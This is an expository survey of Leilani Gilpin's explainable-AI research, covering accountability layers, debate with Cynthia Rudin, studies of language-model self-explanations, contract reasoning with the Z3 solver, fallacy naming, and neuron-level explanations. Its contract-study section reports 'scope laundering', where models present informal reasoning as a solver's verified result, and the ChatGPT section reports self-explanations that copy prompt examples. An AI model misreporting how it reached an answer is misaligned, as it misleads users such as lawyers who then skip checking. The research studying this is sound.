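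In her 2018 talk, Gilpin used the example of a mailbox in a hurricane to show how a system could combine reasons from its parts. The vision monitor on its own would reject the sighting of the mailbox, but a weather sensor's report of high winds would explain it. If the weather sensor reported calm weather instead, the chain of reasons would have a gap, and an investigator would know to check the camera and the weather sensor first.

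The layers are meant to make explanations correctable. When a person gives a wrong explanation, someone can challenge it and the person can take it back, but Gilpin writes that a machine's explanation can't be corrected. She suggests adding layers of information for interpretation, annotation and confidence. A set of her slides, also called *Accountability Layers*, starts with a baseline layer of ordinary machine learning and adds layers for explanation, expert annotation and refinement, with newly learned labels leading to a better model.

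Tracing a failure to a part does not settle who is responsible for it. A LiDAR unit cannot be held liable, and in Tempe, Uber had disabled emergency braking. Gilpin and colleagues had acknowledged in the paper on society that a system can give a good outside explanation without addressing who is responsible. They added that people need recourse, the power to change a system whose output they dispute. "Accountability Layers" could supply evidence for such a dispute, but someone would still have to create a procedure for hearing disputes.

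### Cynthia Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that researchers should not explain opaque models for high-stakes decisions but build models that are interpretable from the start. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, her 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, argues that explanations added to opaque models can mislead. Gilpin's 2018 review partly supports this. A stand-in like LIME's is useful because it is simpler than the network, but that simplicity also means its output will sometimes differ from the network's. If the outputs always matched, an engineer could use the stand-in instead of the network.

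Gilpin and colleagues responded in a footnote to the 2022 paper. They agree that an interpretable model is preferable, all else being equal, but write that replacing the opaque part of a self-driving car is not feasible if the car uses a proprietary model or has to react in real time.

I don't think either reason is strong.

Companies choose whether to keep a model proprietary, and in 2018 Gilpin asked them to open their code. A short list of rules usually runs faster than a deep network. Hand-written rules are weak at vision, however, which is a better reason to use a deep network than secrecy or speed.

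Rudin also co-authored a neural network that classifies a picture by comparing it with similar examples. In the paper on society, Gilpin and colleagues called such methods clearly interpretable but said they gave no unique insight into why the model made its decision. That is a little harsh, since the comparison produces the answer, although how the network measures similarity remains opaque.

Gilpin's more interesting reply is to make explanation part of how the machine works. In "Accountability Layers" she asks for self-explaining architectures that help to anticipate failures "instead of providing justifications post hoc". She and Rudin both distrust explanations added afterwards for reassurance, but Rudin would replace the opaque part of the system, while Gilpin would surround it with parts that reason in readable rules.

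The monitors in Gilpin's thesis only partly meet the objection, because they check just the vision network's output. That is enough for a safety check, but a court could not learn from it why the network misread the scene.

Building an explanation into the network doesn't guarantee that it is complete either. In her 2021 lecture, Gilpin labelled attention-based systems interpretable but not complete. The CW-Net road tests partly support Rudin's position, because the displayed concepts determined the car's path with almost no loss in performance. But an opaque network produced those concepts, and they were often wrong.

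### Teaching and public comment on risk

Gilpin's MIT course on the global risks of AI and the AI ethics reading group both date from 2018. She had already worked on policy, mentoring in an introductory MIT class on information policy and co-writing a 2016 law review article on the safety and security of modern vehicles.

Kristen Collins interviewed Gilpin for a podcast of the Hayek Program, a political economy programme at the Mercatus Center. Gilpin said that machines follow rules but struggle to make exceptions to them, according to the center's *Leilani Gilpin on Self-Explaining Machines and Autonomous Cars*. People learn by explaining things to themselves and talking them over, and she suggested that cars could do something similar.

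Her slides for a March 2023 talk, *Explainable AI for Fairness and Accountability*, include the example of a truck carrying traffic lights. A car programmed only with the rule about traffic lights might stop for them, but the lights are unlit and moving at the same speed as the truck, both of which are reasons to ignore them.

On the podcast she also suggested that communities could help decide the rules. A neighbourhood with many pedestrians would probably want to change the priorities in her thesis, which left out everyone outside the car.

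She has also commented on robotaxis in the press. UC Santa Cruz lists her remarks on their safety during civil unrest, in an article about places in San Francisco where Waymo's cars would not go that weekend. The talk abstract from UC Merced, a more recent account of her research, also covers visually impaired people who use AI to interpret pictures, for whom a useful explanation might be an instruction to turn the camera or reword the question. In January 2026, UC Santa Cruz still listed holding people responsible for errors as one reason for her laboratory's work.

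The dangers described in these papers and talks are mostly failures of systems already in use, such as crashes, biased decisions and misdiagnoses. None of the papers or talks discusses the possibility of AI escaping human control or causing a global catastrophe. The title of her working paper with Sussman, "Should we Fear Autonomous Machines?", suggests a broader discussion, but it is unclear whether the paper was ever published.

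## Studies from her laboratory at UC Santa Cruz

Gilpin's AI Explainability and Accountability (AIEA) Lab works on explanations at several levels, from single neurons in an image classifier to whole self-driving cars. Students do much of the research. She and her lab have mentored more than 100 of them, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, according to UC CalCompute Coalition's *Leilani H. Gilpin*. AIEA Lab's *Team* also lists "auditors", who join for a ten-week quarter for course credit, and high-school interns. A 2026 paper on contracts has seven authors, three of whom gave a high school as their affiliation.

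The largest grant in the coalition's profile is a Young Investigator award of $450,000 from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which runs from March 2024 to February 2027 and funds monitors that detect and explain errors in autonomous systems. Air Force Materiel Command's *AFOSR awards $21.5M to scientists, engineers via Young Investigator Program* describes three-year grants of up to $450,000, so this award is the most the programme pays. Underwriters Laboratories, a safety-testing organisation, has provided over $275,000 more through Northwestern University for work on the robustness of explanations and on false statements by language models.

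Gilpin was also general chair of NeSy, the 2025 conference on neuro-symbolic AI (Gilpin, 2025, *CFP Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning (NeSy 2025)*). It brought more than 90 people to Santa Cruz that September. She told UC Santa Cruz that it was the first time the United States had hosted NeSy as a full conference rather than a workshop.

### Asking ChatGPT for its reasons

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) tested whether the explanations a chatbot gives on request match what drives its answers. They gave ChatGPT 100 sentences from film reviews and asked it to classify each as positive or negative, state its confidence and score every word's importance from −1 to 1. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", it gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "Offers" and "rare", and zero to the rest.

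They compared these scores with two standard methods. Occlusion removes one word at a time and records how much the model's prediction changes, while LIME here removes random groups of words instead of covering patches of a photo. To test all three, the group deleted the words that each method ranked highest and looked at the prediction again:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the important words)

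sufficiency = f(x) − f(the important words alone)

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for sentence x. OpenAI did not give access to ChatGPT's internal probabilities, so the group took f(x) from the confidence that ChatGPT wrote down. Deleting the words in a faithful explanation should change the prediction a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should change it little (low sufficiency).

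ChatGPT's explanations did about as well as the standard ones. When it answered first and explained afterwards, its explanations scored 0.27 for comprehensiveness, the same as LIME's and better than occlusion's 0.20, and 0.22 for sufficiency, between LIME's 0.20 and occlusion's 0.23. They also took much less time than LIME's, which took about 20 minutes per sentence. But asking for word scores reduced ChatGPT's accuracy from 92 per cent to 88, or to 85 if it had to explain before answering.

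The three methods tied even though they often picked different words, so either several quite different explanations were equally good or the test could not tell good ones from bad ones. Huang and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility. In the explain-first version, deleting a single word left the prediction exactly unchanged for 82.6 per cent of words. ChatGPT also favoured round numbers and copied the sample scores it was shown. After a sample gave "great" 0.825, ChatGPT gave the word the same score in a new sentence. Huang and colleagues call this copying "fundamentally flawed", since the scores should reflect the model's own reasoning.

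ChatGPT was widely used, but the test was a benchmark of short reviews, and the model is now three years old. Work from the following year was mostly more pessimistic. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that a chatbot's explanation is only more generated text, whereas LIME's output at least explains a mechanism. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) examines three small models, whose explanations agreed well with human judgement but did not always describe how the models reached their answers. Counterfactual explanations, which change the text in a way that should produce a different answer, worked better. Anyone can check one by giving the changed text to the model, but each must be checked separately.

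Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but these are not reliable accounts either. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) cite papers from 2023 and 2025 that found such reasoning often reflects rules of thumb instead of logical inference. Their own study, from Gilpin's lab, tests this more directly by comparing what a model reports with the output of a logic program.

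### Contracts and a logic solver

The models had to decide whether a statement follows from a contract clause, contradicts it or does neither. The clauses came from ContractNLI, a data set built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Its original labels reflect how a lawyer would read the text, so the group relabelled a sample by strict logic. A clause P entails a statement H only if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, meaning that the clause cannot be true while the statement is false.

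Suppose a clause restricts the use of confidential information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". This does not strictly entail that the recipient can use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. The group therefore labelled this pair neutral. Relabelling changed 109 labels, 71 of them from "entailed" to "neutral". The paper gives the sample size as 400 examples, but its label totals add up to 500, so the share that changed was either 27 or 22 per cent.

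The group then tested five language models in several ways. In the simplest, the model answered directly. In another, it translated the text into formal logic and predicted the answer a solver would give. In a third, the group ran the translation through an actual solver, Z3, which checks mechanically whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48 per cent.

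| Model | Plain answer | Model reports the logic's result | Z3 runs the logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. It did for three models, most clearly Claude, but DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did slightly better with a plain answer. Z3's scores were low partly because of bad code. Even after three rounds of repair, 23.6 per cent of DeepSeek's translations and 28.7 per cent of Llama's were unusable.

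More worryingly, models often reported that the logic entailed or contradicted a statement when Z3, given the same formulas, returned "neutral". They had reasoned informally and presented the answer as the solver's. The paper calls this "scope laundering" and found it in every model, at rates from 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 per cent for Qwen (whose rate falls to 28.6 per cent when invalid inputs are excluded).

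A laundered answer can still be right, but a lawyer who believes a solver has checked the contract may not check it again. Claude's reports matched the human labels more often than Z3's results did, because Z3 can only work with the translation it gets, and some translations were wrong. In one of them, the model added obligations that the clause did not contain.

In *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, Wang and Gilpin (2026) propose that when the solver returns "neutral", the system should calculate the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question and ask a lawyer whether the law or the context supplies them. For the clause above, the lawyer might check whether the agreement defines the purpose of disclosure. This division of labour is sensible, but the system would need limits on what counts as an assumption, because it could otherwise settle any question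 by assuming the statement it was supposed to prove.

They also want to train models using a solver's result as the reward, and to build a benchmark for claims that go beyond their cited sources. The experiments used real contracts, but were run on a benchmark rather than in a law office.

### Naming 232 fallacies

Another way to make a model reason by rules is to write the rules into its instructions. Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tried this with logical fallacies in *Follow My Lead*. They gave three commercial models one example of each of 232 fallacies and asked them to name the fallacy in each. With definitions of all 232 in the prompt, the models were right 42 to 44 per cent of the time.

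Results were worse, at about 25 per cent, when models sorted each fallacy first into "formal" or "informal", then into a subcategory and finally into a specific type. A model that chose the wrong subcategory rarely went back to correct it.

The group then turned every definition into a series of yes-or-no questions. Claude Sonnet 4 rose to 55.2 per cent, but GPT-4o fell to 36.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 39.2. The group next added a graph, written in the logic language Prolog, that linked fallacies models tend to confuse, and told the models to check the neighbours of their first choice. One link joined the "accent fallacy", which changes a statement's meaning by stressing a particular word, to "contextomy", which changes the meaning by changing the context. All three models beat their starting scores, with 62.9 per cent for Claude, 52.2 for Gemini and 47.8 for GPT-4o.

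These last gains are probably overstated, because the group built the graph from the models' mistakes in the first test and then tested it on the same 232 statements. The graph therefore contained hints about the errors the models needed to avoid, and a fair test would need new statements.

The models also did not reliably follow the steps. Claude's explanation, when prompted, was that its first classifications often came from intuitive pattern recognition. Such self-explanations are weak evidence, but another result suggests the same. Asking the model the questions in separate queries raised accuracy on 27 examples from about 55 to 67 per cent, but it took two days, which would be too slow for most uses. The models were public products, but the statements were textbook examples, which are tidier than the arguments people make online.

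### What a neuron responds to

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of relying on its own account. In an image classifier, a neuron produces a map of activations, high in some parts of a picture and low in others. Network Dissection, a 2017 method whose developers included Gilpin's co-author David Bau, finds the concept whose location best matches the neuron's high activations. In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas, a member of Gilpin's thesis committee, extended the method to compositional explanations, which are logical combinations of concepts such as "(cat AND white) OR dog".

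The score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that the neuron and the formula share divided by the number that either one covers:

IoU = |N ∩ L| / |N ∪ L|

N is the set of pixels where the neuron is active, and L is the set of pixels that fit the formula. If N has 100 pixels, L has 120, and they share 80, the two sets together cover 100 + 120 − 80 = 140 pixels, so the score is 80/140, or about 0.57. Real scores for a neuron's strongest activations are lower, often between 0.04 and 0.08. At 0.08, two sets of these sizes would share only about 16 pixels.

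Finding the best formula is hard because 1,198 concepts and the connectives AND, OR and AND NOT can form about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. Researchers have therefore used beam search, which keeps the few best single concepts, adds another concept to each, and again keeps only the best. This search can miss a good formula that starts with a mediocre concept.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found a way to search the whole space of formulas without scoring every one. Biagio La Rosa is a researcher in her department. Gilpin lists the paper in *Publications* under ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. For each partial formula, their program calculates the highest score any extension could reach and a score it can guarantee. If one partial formula cannot score above 0.05 and another is guaranteed at least 0.06,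 the program drops the first and all its extensions. To make these limits tight, it separates pixels with one label from pixels with several. It can calculate exactly how a connective affects the first group, and estimates only where labels overlap.

They used this to check explanations from beam search for three standard image classifiers. In the data set with many overlapping labels, 9 per cent of the explanations were suboptimal for ResNet, 23 per cent for AlexNet and 39 per cent for DenseNet. The improvements were small. For the ResNet neurons on which the two searches disagreed, the average score rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

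The wording of a description can change more than its score. Beam search described one neuron as responding to ball pits or flowers, but not in dining rooms. The data set has no pictures of ball pits in dining rooms, so it can't show whether the neuron ignores them, as a reader might conclude. The optimal description applies the dining-room exception only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms in the data set.

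No other formula scores higher than the optimal one, given the same pictures, concepts, connectives, maximum length and range of activations, but the optimal formula can still score only 0.04, which is a poor match. Optimality also doesn't show that the concept list contains the right idea or that the neuron affects the network's decisions. With the overlapping labels, the search took about 96 minutes per neuron, so a layer of 512 neurons would take about 34 days if a machine handled them one by one. An improved beam search from the same paper needs about two minutes per neuron.

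*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a method that lets a user type in any list of concepts, which a second neural network then marks in the pictures. Earlier methods needed people to label every pixel in advance, so they could find only the concepts in those labels.

The method helped most with a classifier of bird species, whose pictures had no suitable labels. Labels borrowed from a set of everyday scenes had produced nonsense, such as matching a neuron to "pool table". The new method's average score for the strongest activations was 0.077, against 0.052 for the borrowed labels. In a study with 100 people, its explanations for the bird classifier averaged 4.30 out of 5 for relevance, against 1.51. They scored lower on alignment than those from a method with a fixed vocabulary (3.32 against 3.83), perhaps because that method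 often answered only "bird", which is hard to fault.

Machine labelling is convenient, but it means that one opaque network helps to explain another. On pictures that people had also labelled, explanations based on human and machine labels shared only 56 per cent of their concepts for the strongest activations. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" instead of "video player", but the labelling network also mistook vertical tanks for arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest looking at the pictures to catch such errors.

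Both papers study research classifiers that are not part of any working product. The optimal search has so far been used only on convolutional networks, an older design for vision. La Rosa and Gilpin leave transformers, the design behind today's language models, for later work.

### Dangerous scenes and frames for driving

In *A Framework for Generating Dangerous Scenes for Testing Robustness*, Xu, Mi and Gilpin (2022) tried to fill the gap in public driving data that had led Gilpin to use artificial errors in her thesis. Their program, DANGER, changes the positions of vehicles in an existing scene and sends the result to a renderer. They made five dangerous scenes, including cars cutting in, changing lanes and leaving a parking lot.

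The scenes came from Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated copy of real street recordings. They can be used to test whether a vision program still recognises a car that cuts in, but not whether a real car would avoid it. In a later master's thesis, *A Framework for Generating Dangerous Scenes*, Xu compared explanations for original and altered driving data to see whether small changes in the input affected the explanations. This check is useful to developers, but it doesn't test a car on the road either.

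The Air Force award supports a successor to ADE, the thesis system in which a car's parts check one another. The successor uses frames, an old idea from symbolic AI. A frame is a template for a familiar situation, with slots for what it usually contains. A frame for a junction might have slots for fixed traffic lights, a crossing and waiting cars. The traffic lights on the back of a truck in Gilpin's 2023 talk would not fit the slot for fixed lights, which would give the system a specific reason to treat them as suspect. ADE's monitors mostly checked one object or manoeuvre at a time, whereas a frame can describe how the parts of a scene belong together.

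In *Frame-Based Scenes Understanding*, Liu and Gilpin (2025) apply the idea to what they call "introspective perception" in autonomous driving. Gilpin's publication list and project descriptions include no trial on a road car, and in the abstract from UC Merced she describes her work on explanations for whole driving systems as ongoing.
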